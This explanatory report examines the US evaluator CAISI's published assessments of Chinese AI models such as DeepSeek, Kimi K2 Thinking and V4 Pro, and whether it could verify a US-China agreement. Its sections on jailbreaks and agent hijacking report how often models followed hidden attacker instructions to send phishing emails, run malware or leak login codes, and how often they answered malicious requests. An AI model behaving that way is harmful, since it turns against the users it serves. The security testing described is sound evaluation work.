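# Government evaluators publishing assessments of rival nations' AI models

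## The evaluators, their mandates and what a verifier does

Some governments now test AI models from rival countries and publish the results. In the United States, this is done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. CAISI has published reports on Chinese models since September 2025. The first covered three models from DeepSeek. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security, and repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives.

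If the United States and China later sign an agreement limiting what either side may build or release, somebody will have to check that each side is keeping to it. CAISI already employs people who know how to test Chinese models, so it, or a successor with the same staff and methods, could get part of that job. It would then be judging China's compliance after years of reporting that Chinese models were weak, insecure and prone to propaganda. Whether China would accept those judgments, and whether it should, depends a good deal on what the office is, whom it answers to and what it would be judging.

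### How the AI Safety Institute became CAISI

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up under a 2023 executive order (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). It gets access to American companies' models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026. The newer agreements allow testing before and after a model's release.

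On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI, dropping the word "safety" from its name. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that censorship and regulation had gone on too long "under the guise of national security". The office stayed inside NIST and received a new six-part mandate.

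Much of that mandate is typical of a measurement agency. CAISI writes guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and helps industry develop voluntary standards. It runs unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and develops evaluation methods with other parts of the government, including the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

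Two parts of CAISI's mandate concern foreign systems. It is to assess the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems", the spread of foreign systems and the state of international competition. It is also to look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a system misbehave.

The last part is closer to diplomacy. CAISI represents US interests abroad, guards against what it considers burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and works with NIST colleagues to secure US "dominance" of international AI standards. So the office that tests Chinese models also has a duty to promote their competitors, which would give a critic in Beijing enough grounds to object.

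Seven weeks later the Trump administration added an explicit instruction to publish. The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) directs CAISI to research and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models (the most capable ones of their time), under a heading about free speech and American values. CAISI is to check the models for censorship and alignment with Communist Party talking points. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves room to withhold a report, and the instruction does not specify who decides. The same list of actions contains no matching order to publish evaluations of American models. It addresses ideological bias in those models through procurement, saying that the government should buy only from developers who keep their systems objective.

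Elsewhere in the plan, the administration repeated the June tasks on adversaries' systems almost word for word and added that CAISI should carry them out with national security agencies. It also listed CAISI, with the intelligence community and the National Security Council, among the bodies that are to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. This matters if CAISI later becomes a verifier, because a state that admits inspectors will want to know what else they are collecting.

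The emphasis has changed little since. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI. Four were about spreading American AI at home and abroad, deploying it securely and protecting it from adversaries. The fifth was to track strategic competition between the United States and China.

By November 2026 the office had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The federal government had by then replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its own vocabulary. Terrill (2026) covered that change for the military press in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. The mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is nearly identical to that of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", and still includes the tasks on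 adversary systems. The office published its assessments of Chinese models under its older name, CAISI.

None of these duties has its own statute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the office into law and rename it again, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without such a law, a future Commerce secretary can rewrite the mandate much as Lutnick did, and a foreign government would have to consider that risk when deciding whether to rely on the office.

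### Money and staff

CAISI is small. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop. Its closest counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. UK AISI says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. That funding is about $88 million at the exchange rate in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

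Published comparisons of CAISI's budget with the British institute's differ, mostly because of a loan. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts the British budget at about eight times CAISI's. Transformer puts it at almost six times, because it counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund in CAISI's budget, for a total of about $15 million. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff, which suggests that CAISI has a few dozen people.

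CAISI lacks money and authority more than skill. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models, and Transformer describes the office as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But in 2026 its directors changed in quick succession and publication of its model assessments halted. Roll Call reported that Rep. Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of the House bill, called the $20 million a year it would authorize "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, which he then withdrew.

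The British institute has more money but no regulatory power either. Its researchers do not learn how the leading models are trained, according to The New York Times, and it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Neither body can compel even developers in its own country to give it access. The agreement itself would have to give a verifier that power over foreign developers.

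### The International Network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings evaluators together from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, although it has formed a similar institute of its own. The Network was created in November 2024 and was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its main product so far is guidance on how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and keep proper logs, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Network does not verify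 anything, and it has no power to inspect anyone or rule on compliance. The American member, CAISI, does not treat it as politically neutral. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) includes "counter authoritarian influence" among CAISI's stated aims for taking part.

### What the testers do

A model's *weights* are the numbers, learned in training, that determine its output. A model is *open-weight* when its developer publishes them, and anyone with the hardware can then download and test it. A US office can therefore examine open-weight Chinese models without the developers' cooperation. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes that users can inspect such a model and run it entirely on American machines, so that no data flows to China.

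A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. A New York Times reporter watched British testers jailbreak a chatbot that had declined to help with making anthrax. They sent it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it produced a recipe.

*Agent hijacking* is an attack on AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. The attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of its user's instructions.

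A *private benchmark* is a test set that the evaluator keeps unpublished so that developers cannot train their models on it. CAISI uses some private benchmarks alongside public tests. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible but would still withhold sensitive material, such as questions about weapons. However, outsiders cannot check unpublished questions, and this includes the developer of a model that did badly.

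### Evaluation and verification

Evaluating a model means measuring what it can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold, while verifying an agreement means checking whether a party is keeping its commitments. How much the two overlap depends on the commitment. If the parties agree not to release models with weak safeguards, verification consists mostly of testing released models. If they agree to limit the size of training runs, testing released models helps very little, because a developer may have a larger model in a data center it has never disclosed. CAISI has access only to Chinese models whose weights have been published.

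A verifier also has to decide whether a state is "compliant" or "not compliant" under a rule that both sides agreed beforehand, and a finding of "not compliant" is an accusation against that state. An evaluator that fails to get dangerous help out of a model can report the failure and leave open whether a better attempt would have succeeded, but a verifier with the same result still has to choose one of the two findings.

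Four properties of such a finding are easy to confuse. *Accuracy* means that the finding is correct. *Impartiality* means that it does not depend on whose model or conduct the evaluator is judging. *Independence* means that no party with a stake in the result directs the evaluator. *Acceptance* means that the judged party is willing to treat the finding as settling the matter.

A finding can be accurate even if the laboratory that reports it is not impartial. In a hypothetical case, countries A and B agree that neither will permit the release of an open-weight model that complies with more than 10% of a list of hacking requests when jailbroken. A's national laboratory tests B's newest model and reports 40%. Other laboratories repeat the test and get about the same result, so the finding is accurate. A's laboratory then tests A's own model with gentler jailbreaks and reports 8%, though the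 jailbreaks it used on B's model would have produced 25%.

If the laboratory now uses the same jailbreaks on both models and publishes both results, 40% for B's model and 25% for A's, it has acted impartially. It is still not independent, because it belongs to A's trade ministry and the minister could have blocked the embarrassing 25%. Its result also lacks acceptance, since B rejects the 40% because the laboratory will not show anyone its prompts. If the two countries then send a joint team, which writes poor prompts, gets 6% from B's model and declares it compliant, and both governments sign, the result is accepted but wrong.

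Testing and inspection bodies in other industries have long had to deal with this, and two international standards cover them: ISO/IEC 17025 for testing and calibration laboratories and ISO/IEC 17020 for inspection bodies. Both define impartiality as objectivity, which means that conflicts of interest don't exist or have been resolved so that they don't distort the body's work. Independence is a separate matter, and the 2012 edition of 17020 required impartiality even from in-house inspection units that serve their own parent organization, which had their own category.

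By that standard, a government laboratory can qualify as an evaluator, but it has to identify and address its conflicts of interest, some of which are easier to address than others. Ian Hogarth, the chair of UK AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, at considerable personal cost according to The New York Times. The sale removed a conflict over one company. Selling shares would not remove the conflict of an evaluator whose written mandate includes advancing its own country's AI industry. Separating the testing from the promotion would require changing that mandate.

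There are three main views of what this means for a body that publishes assessments of a rival's models. The first is that publishing disqualifies the body as a verifier, because the rival will see it as a party to the contest however good its tests are. The second is that publishing is legitimate, and that an evaluator earns credibility through a record of findings that outsiders can check. The third is that looking for a neutral evaluator is a mistake, because rivals can verify an agreement together, each relying on its own experts and on methods that both have examined.

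## The 2025 US evaluation of DeepSeek

The US State and Commerce Departments were jointly grading Chinese models on their politics before the Action Plan directed CAISI to publish anything. Reuters reported on a memo about this work in July 2025, about two weeks before the plan came out. Pakistan Today published a version of the story, *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025), dated July 10.

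Officials asked each model standard lists of questions in Chinese and English, according to the longer Reuters text in The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*. They recorded whether the model engaged with each question and, if it did, how closely its answer followed Beijing's talking points. The models included DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.

The Chinese models supported Beijing's positions significantly more often than American models did, for example by backing China's claims to disputed islands in the South China Sea. On subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, R1 often responded with stock praise of Beijing's commitment to "stability and social harmony". The officials also saw more signs of censorship in each new version of the Chinese models. Reuters gave no scores, so the size of these differences is unclear.

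The result was predictable, because Beijing openly requires models to respect "core socialist values", and a developer that complies will produce a model that leans towards Beijing's views. A State Department official told Reuters that the evaluations might eventually be made public to raise the alarm about slanted Chinese AI tools. This campaigning reason for publishing, which the official gave before CAISI had published any report on a Chinese model, is more relevant to CAISI's later position than the result is. The Chinese embassy's spokesperson, Liu Pengyu, wrote that China was building its own system of AI governance, balancing "development and security", but did not respond to the memo.

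Reuters did not identify the Commerce office involved. CAISI is part of Commerce and later built private benchmarks with help from unnamed "other federal agencies", so it may have used the July questions in its September tests. NIST's press release contains nothing to confirm this.

### What CAISI compared

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on September 30, 2025. The report is 69 pages long, according to Mireles' *U.S. NIST Report on DeepSeek* (2025). Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) described it as the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against leading American models.

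DeepSeek had startled the technology industry that January with R1, an open-weight model that performed well and had cost relatively little to train. CAISI tested R1, a May update called R1-0528, and V3.1, an August release that was the most capable of the three. CryptoRank noted that DeepSeek had released newer versions by the time the report appeared. CAISI did not test those. The American models in the comparison were OpenAI's GPT-5, the smaller and cheaper GPT-5-mini, and the open-weight gpt-oss, along with Anthropic's Opus 4.

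CAISI used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some were public, and others were private benchmarks that CAISI had built with academic institutions and federal agencies. The press release contains no breakdown of results by type.

CAISI downloaded the DeepSeek models' weights and ran the models itself instead of using DeepSeek's online service, as Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. This was a good choice because DeepSeek could have added filters to its service or changed it between tests, and would have received all of CAISI's questions. Outsiders can also repeat the public tests on the same weights.

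Ticong's article describes all seven models as running this way, but that can't be right. OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Opus 4, so CAISI must have had some form of access through the companies. A company that hosts its own model can add extra filters, which would help the model in a security test. The release contains no information about whether any such filters were active.

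### Performance

According to NIST, the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved "over 20% more tasks". The release has no scores for individual benchmarks, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published that December, lists the same DeepSeek and American models' results on eight of the benchmarks. These results match the figures Ticong took from the September report wherever the two overlap.

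| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Cyber | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| Cybench | Cyber | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Science and knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| MMMLU | Science and knowledge | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 82.7 |
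| GPQA | Science and knowledge | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 75.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 58.3 |

*Percentage of tasks solved.*

"Over 20% more tasks" could mean 20 percentage points or 20% more in relative terms. On Cybench, GPT-5 leads V3.1 by 33.5 points, which is 84% more tasks solved. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4 leads by about 12 points, or 22% more tasks. The relative reading fits better, since Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives the range for these subjects as 20% to 80% more.

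The American lead over DeepSeek depends heavily on which American model is compared. GPT-5 beats V3.1 on all eight benchmarks in the table. V3.1 beats Opus 4 on three of them, GPQA and the two mathematics tests, and beats gpt-oss on six, losing only in cybersecurity. Gpt-oss was the only American open-weight model in the comparison, so for someone choosing between open-weight models in September 2025, V3.1 had the advantage on these scores in most subjects outside cybersecurity.

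DeepSeek was also improving fast, and its scores on both Cybench and SWE-bench Verified more than doubled between R1 in January and V3.1 in August. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute that favors tighter controls on chip exports to China, considered this the main lesson. FDD's *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025) describes the progress as "dramatic" and the models as nearly equal to American ones in science and mathematics. The comparison is accurate for MMLU-Pro, where V3.1 is less than a point behind GPT-5, but overstates V3.1's performance on OTIS-AIME, where it is 14 points behind.

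CAISI later found a small flaw in the cyber comparison. NIST reported that CAISI had reviewed transcripts of its Cybench tests and found three instances in which GPT-5 had solved a challenge by looking up the answer online, and none for R1 or R1-0528. Cybench has 40 tasks, so even if each instance had given GPT-5 credit for a whole task, removing all three would lower its score by 7.5 points and leave it 26 points ahead of V3.1.

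Test settings are a bigger source of uncertainty. Daily Security Review reports that CAISI's measurements differed from developers' published scores for their own models, particularly in software engineering, where the developers' figures tended to be higher. CAISI attributed the differences to the software that lets a model act as an agent, the tools available, the amount of text a model may process on each task, variations in the dataset, and chance. An agreement that limited capability would also need to specify the test settings, because a tester could otherwise move a model above or below the limit by changing them.

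### Cost

NIST reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to reach a similar level on the 13 performance benchmarks. Axios identified the American model as GPT-5-mini. According to Ticong, CAISI counted the cost of completing tasks, including retries and tool use. This measure is more useful than list prices because a model with a low list price can become expensive if it needs several attempts.

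Still, the cost finding is based on a single pair of models. CAISI chose GPT-5-mini because it was in roughly the same performance class as V3.1, and it acknowledged the limits of the comparison, according to Daily Security Review. NIST's heading in the release was broader: "DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable U.S. models." The release has no cost figures for GPT-5 or Opus 4, which had the large leads in cyber and software engineering. It also has no evidence that any one model combined GPT-5's performance with GPT-5-mini's savings.

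An open-weight model also has no single price, because any company can host it and charge what it likes. The release omits the price CAISI used. Response times have a similar problem. Ticong's article gives an average of 1.7 seconds for DeepSeek and 1.2 seconds for the leading American models, but someone who runs V3.1 on faster hardware will get faster answers.

MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* misstated the 35% figure, saying that DeepSeek's models cost 35% *more* than a comparable American one. This understates the gap that CAISI measured. If V3.1 costs $100 for a set of tasks and GPT-5-mini costs $65, GPT-5-mini is 35% cheaper, but V3.1 is 54% more expensive.

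### Hijacking and jailbreaks

CAISI ran its agent-hijacking tests in a simulated environment, where some hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, or passed on users' login details. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than the American frontier models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.

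The release does not identify the testing software. According to NIST, CAISI had earlier extended AgentDojo, a public framework for this kind of test, with scenarios for running an attacker's code, stealing databases and automating phishing. The September results involve similar harms, so CAISI may have used its extended version.

The release also omits the rates behind the ratio of 12, which could be 12% and 1% or 60% and 5%. A company deciding whether to let an agent read its email would see those as very different risks. Secondary accounts of the full report give some of the rates. According to Ticong, R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for American models. Daily Security Review reports that V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model produced none, so no ratio can be calculated for that result.

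The twelvefold ratio does not exaggerate the problem, because an agent that obeys an attacker in a third or a half of attempts is unsafe to use without further protection, whatever the American figure is. CAISI found that gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, "matched or exceeded" the robustness of the DeepSeek models, which is a much weaker claim than a twelvefold advantage. Some of the gap may therefore be between closed frontier models and open-weight ones, rather than between American and Chinese developers.

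NIST reported that, with a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. DeepSeek's models helped with most of the harmful requests in this test, while the American open-weight model gpt-oss did not. Ticong gives ranges of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models on requests for phishing, malware and other restricted help. In both sets of figures, the difference is too large for small changes in scoring to explain.

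The 8% is harder to interpret because it comes from a well-known technique, and developers can train their models to resist attacks they know about. A more persistent attack, like that of the British testers, might still succeed where a familiar one rarely does. CAISI also does not explain in the release how it judged whether a response was detailed or accurate enough to help anybody do harm.

These details would matter a great deal to a verifier applying the 10% limit from the earlier hypothetical agreement. R1-0528 would fail by a wide margin under almost any version of the test. The American models would pass with an average of 8%, but Ticong's range goes up to 12%, so some American results could be over the limit. A slightly stronger jailbreak might push the average over it too, so whether the American models passed would depend on who chose the attack.

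### Party narratives

NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as the American reference models. In the test, the models answered 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review.

The underlying rates are low, even though the questions were chosen for their sensitivity. On one dataset, V3.1 matched misleading party talking points in about 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, while the American models did so in 2 to 3%, according to Ticong. V3.1's rate was therefore 1.7 to 2.5 times the American rate in English, a difference of two or three percentage points, and four to six times the American rate in Chinese, a difference of nine or ten points. "Four times as many" is accurate, but it could easily suggest a model that recites propaganda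 most of the time.

CAISI later described R1-0528, not V3.1, as the most censored Chinese model it had tested. The fourfold figure is for "DeepSeek models" in general, and CAISI did not explain in the release how it combined the models and languages into one number.

The 5% figure also needs careful interpretation. In December, CAISI called its measure the "CCP alignment score" and defined it as the average percentage of party talking points that a model aligns with when answering a question, which is different from the percentage of answers containing propaganda. If there were 20 questions with four talking points each, a model would score 5% whether it repeated all four in one answer or one in each of four answers, with none in the rest, although the second case affects four times as many answers.

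The short December definition also does not cover refusals. A model that declined to discuss Tiananmen at all would repeat no talking points, so it could score zero and look uncensored. The officials in July had recorded separately whether a model engaged with a question. CAISI may have dealt with refusals in some other way.

NIST does not say in its release who wrote the questions, who drew up the list of narratives and from what source, or whether people or another AI model scored the answers. It refers readers to Section 7 of the full report for the method. It also mentions "narrative flags" in the dataset, which suggests that the testers decided in advance which party claims to look for.

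Whoever made the list had to judge whether the party promotes each claim and whether the claim is inaccurate or misleading. The second judgment is easy when a model denies a well-documented event. It is harder for disputes such as the one over the South China Sea islands, where the two governments disagree about law and history, and a model can describe China's claim without endorsing it. An American agency can make and defend these judgments, but it would have great trouble getting China to agree to the list.

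CAISI put the same questions to the American models, which is better than testing only the Chinese ones. But a test made of Chinese party narratives cannot detect an American slant, as Hartford complained in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. The choice of American models also mattered, because CAISI left out Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok had begun endorsing Hitler in the same week that Reuters reported on the State and Commerce tests.

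Because CAISI ran the weights itself, the censorship must come from the model's training rather than from a filter on DeepSeek's servers. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether the model was deliberately tuned to censor or learned to do so from censored Chinese text.

### The evaluators' caveats and the secretary's statement

CAISI described its results as preliminary. In passages MeriTalk quoted, it wrote that including models did not imply endorsement or "assert their superiority over any other model", on a specific task or in general. It added that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations". According to Daily Security Review, the evaluators limited their conclusions to the subjects and configurations they had tested, and called for later work on more kinds of deployment.

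Some of these disclaimers are routine, as NIST has long attached similar ones to publications that mention commercial products. The disclaimer that no model is being called superior fits awkwardly in a report that ranks models by score. The warnings about configurations and limited coverage are more substantive because they apply directly to the results on software engineering and cost.

Lutnick's statement, near the top of the press release, contains no such limits. He called the report a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and said it was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He also said DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", and promised that his department would ensure continued American leadership.

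Several of these claims go beyond what CAISI tested. The "American AI" it tested was four models from two companies. "Trailing far behind" describes V3.1's cyber results against GPT-5, but not its results on general knowledge or against gpt-oss. The remark about "foreign AI" has the least support, since CAISI tested one Chinese developer and no models from France, Canada or any other foreign country.

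Some of the politics came from the evaluators as well as from Lutnick. They wrote that growing use of DeepSeek's models "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security, which is a policy judgment as well as a measurement, although "may" makes it much weaker than "dangerous". NIST's unsigned text in the release also overreaches in places. It lists adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lags, but its only finding on adoption is that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January, and it gives no American figure for comparison. Ticong reports that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, about 25% more than the American open-weight model had received in its first month.

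MeriTalk's article includes CAISI's disclaimers, but its headline attributes Secretary Lutnick's phrase "American AI dominates" to the CAISI report. Rep. Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped the report would win more bipartisan support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. FDD used the report to argue for broader export controls, on the grounds that DeepSeek was catching up.

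## The US reports on Chinese models from December 2025 to 2026

CAISI published a second assessment ten weeks after the DeepSeek report and had published at least four more by September 2026. Each covers one model, and most are far shorter than the DeepSeek report. Over this period the Chinese models improved and CAISI changed what it tested. In May 2026 it also began to express the gap between US and Chinese models as a *capability lag*, the time between the release of a leading model and that of a rival's model that matches it.

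### Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025. CAISI tested it that month and published the results on December 12. NIST called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but said it was behind the leading American models and "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1.

Kimi K2 Thinking beat V3.1 on seven of the report's eight benchmarks and tied on the other, Cybench. Most of the gains were small. NIST singled out cyber and mathematics as subjects with modest improvement, but they had the three largest gains: 13.8 points on CVE-Bench and just under 7 on each of the two mathematics tests. Kimi K2 Thinking also had the highest score of any model on the SMT 2025 mathematics test, with 93.1% against 91.8% for GPT-5. The difference is less than one problem out of 58, which is effectively a tie, and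 NIST did not mention it in its written findings.

The model had few users. A month after its release, its downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, were only 10% of DeepSeek R1's at the same age and less than 5% of gpt-oss's.

CAISI also repeated its test of Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives, this time in four languages. In Chinese, Kimi K2 Thinking was one of the most censored models in the series, with a CCP alignment score of about 26%, similar to that of DeepSeek's R1-0528. Its score was 7% in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic.

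CAISI had expanded its set of questions and narratives since September, when V3.1 scored about 12% in Chinese, and NIST warned that the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. The 26% therefore does not show that Chinese models had become more censored. The comparison with R1-0528 is sound because CAISI ran both models on the new set.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

The next report, published on May 1, 2026, had a different design. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. It was also the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated by then.

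| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
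| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| *Overall rating* | | *1260* | *999* | *749* | *800* |

*Scores in percent. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's cyber score from a sample of the tasks.*

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, while CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Each side picked its own benchmarks, and most of the disagreement comes from tests that DeepSeek did not report. These included PortBench, a private CAISI benchmark in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and a non-public version of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

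CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the American reference model on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53% less to 41% more. In 2025, CAISI had found the American reference model cheaper than DeepSeek's.

CAISI used GPT-5.4 mini as the reference model because it was the only American model left after excluding those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (the small unit of text by which companies bill). It then compared the cost of using the two models on tasks that both solved. DeepSeek charged more than twice as much for new input, but less for output and about a fifth as much for input that the model had already processed. An agent that rereads the same files many times benefits from that last discount, so which model is cheaper may depend on the kind of work.

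### From test scores to a single number

The overall ratings come from *item response theory*, a method that exam researchers developed to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. It can compare students who took different exams, as long as the exams overlap enough. CAISI treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as a question.

In the version CAISI uses, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

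p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The probability is one half when ability equals difficulty, approaches 1 as ability rises above difficulty, and approaches 0 as ability falls below it. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the table of results. For the V4 Pro report, that table covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including some older ones.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their ability, because the difficulty cancels out. CAISI reports ability on a scale like chess Elo ratings, on which each 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

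GPT-5.5's rating was 1260 and V4 Pro's was 800, a difference of 460 points. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are therefore 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time (odds of 1 to 1), GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 to 1, a success rate of 93%. On a task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time. Each rating has a margin of error of 28 points, so if the errors are independent, the true odds ratio is probably between 11 and 18.

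An odds ratio of 14 seems too large for the scores in the table. On the cyber benchmark, 71% against 32% is an odds ratio of only about five, and the ratio is smaller on most of the others. Much of the discrepancy comes from averaging. If V4 Pro solves half of a benchmark's tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, it scores 50%. GPT-5.5 should then solve the first half 99% of the time and the second half 61% of the time, for a score of 80%. That is an odds ratio of four for the whole benchmark, even though the ratio on every task is 14.

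A more serious problem is that the method assumes only one kind of ability. Opus 4.6 is rated 199 points above V4 Pro, so its odds of solving any given task should be about three times as good. But V4 Pro scored higher on FrontierScience and on all three mathematics tests. Some of these leads are small enough to be due to chance, but a model with three times the odds should not trail on four of nine benchmarks. The rating is best understood as an average over subjects in which the two models' relative strengths differ a lot.

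### How the choice of tests moves the lag

CAISI calculates a Chinese model's lag by finding when earlier American models reached the same rating. V4 Pro's estimated eight-month lag therefore depends on everything that went into the rating, including how much each subject counted.

CAISI weighted the five subjects equally, and the benchmarks equally within each subject. The single cyber benchmark therefore counted for a fifth of the total, as did the single test of abstract reasoning. V4 Pro was 39 points behind GPT-5.5 on the cyber benchmark and 33 behind on abstract reasoning. It was at most 3 points behind on the three mathematics tests, which together counted for another fifth.

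The size of the gap depends on the choice and weighting of benchmarks. In a rough calculation that averages the scores, V4 Pro is 20 points behind GPT-5.5 with CAISI's weights, about 14 points behind with all nine benchmarks weighted equally, and about 17 points behind with CAISI's weights but without abstract reasoning. These figures do not convert into months, because CAISI fitted a statistical model instead of averaging scores, but either change would also shorten the lag.

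CAISI has good reasons for its weighting. Three similar mathematics contests should not count three times as much as hacking, and models now score above 90% on those contests, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. But another evaluator could defend different weights, and China's evaluators would have an obvious reason to prefer weights that gave mathematics a larger share.

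CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, which guards against picking tests because V4 Pro did badly on them. This protection is incomplete because CAISI already knew from its earlier reports that DeepSeek's models were weak at cyber tasks. CAISI's chart explaining its disagreement with DeepSeek is also selective, because one half contains only benchmarks on which V4 Pro trails.

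Results on private tests are also hard to interpret. V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and 44% on PortBench, which is not. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, had a similar gap, scoring 73% and 41%, so the gap alone doesn't show that DeepSeek trained its model on the public test. PortBench may be harder for models of this strength, but DeepSeek can't investigate because the tasks are unpublished.

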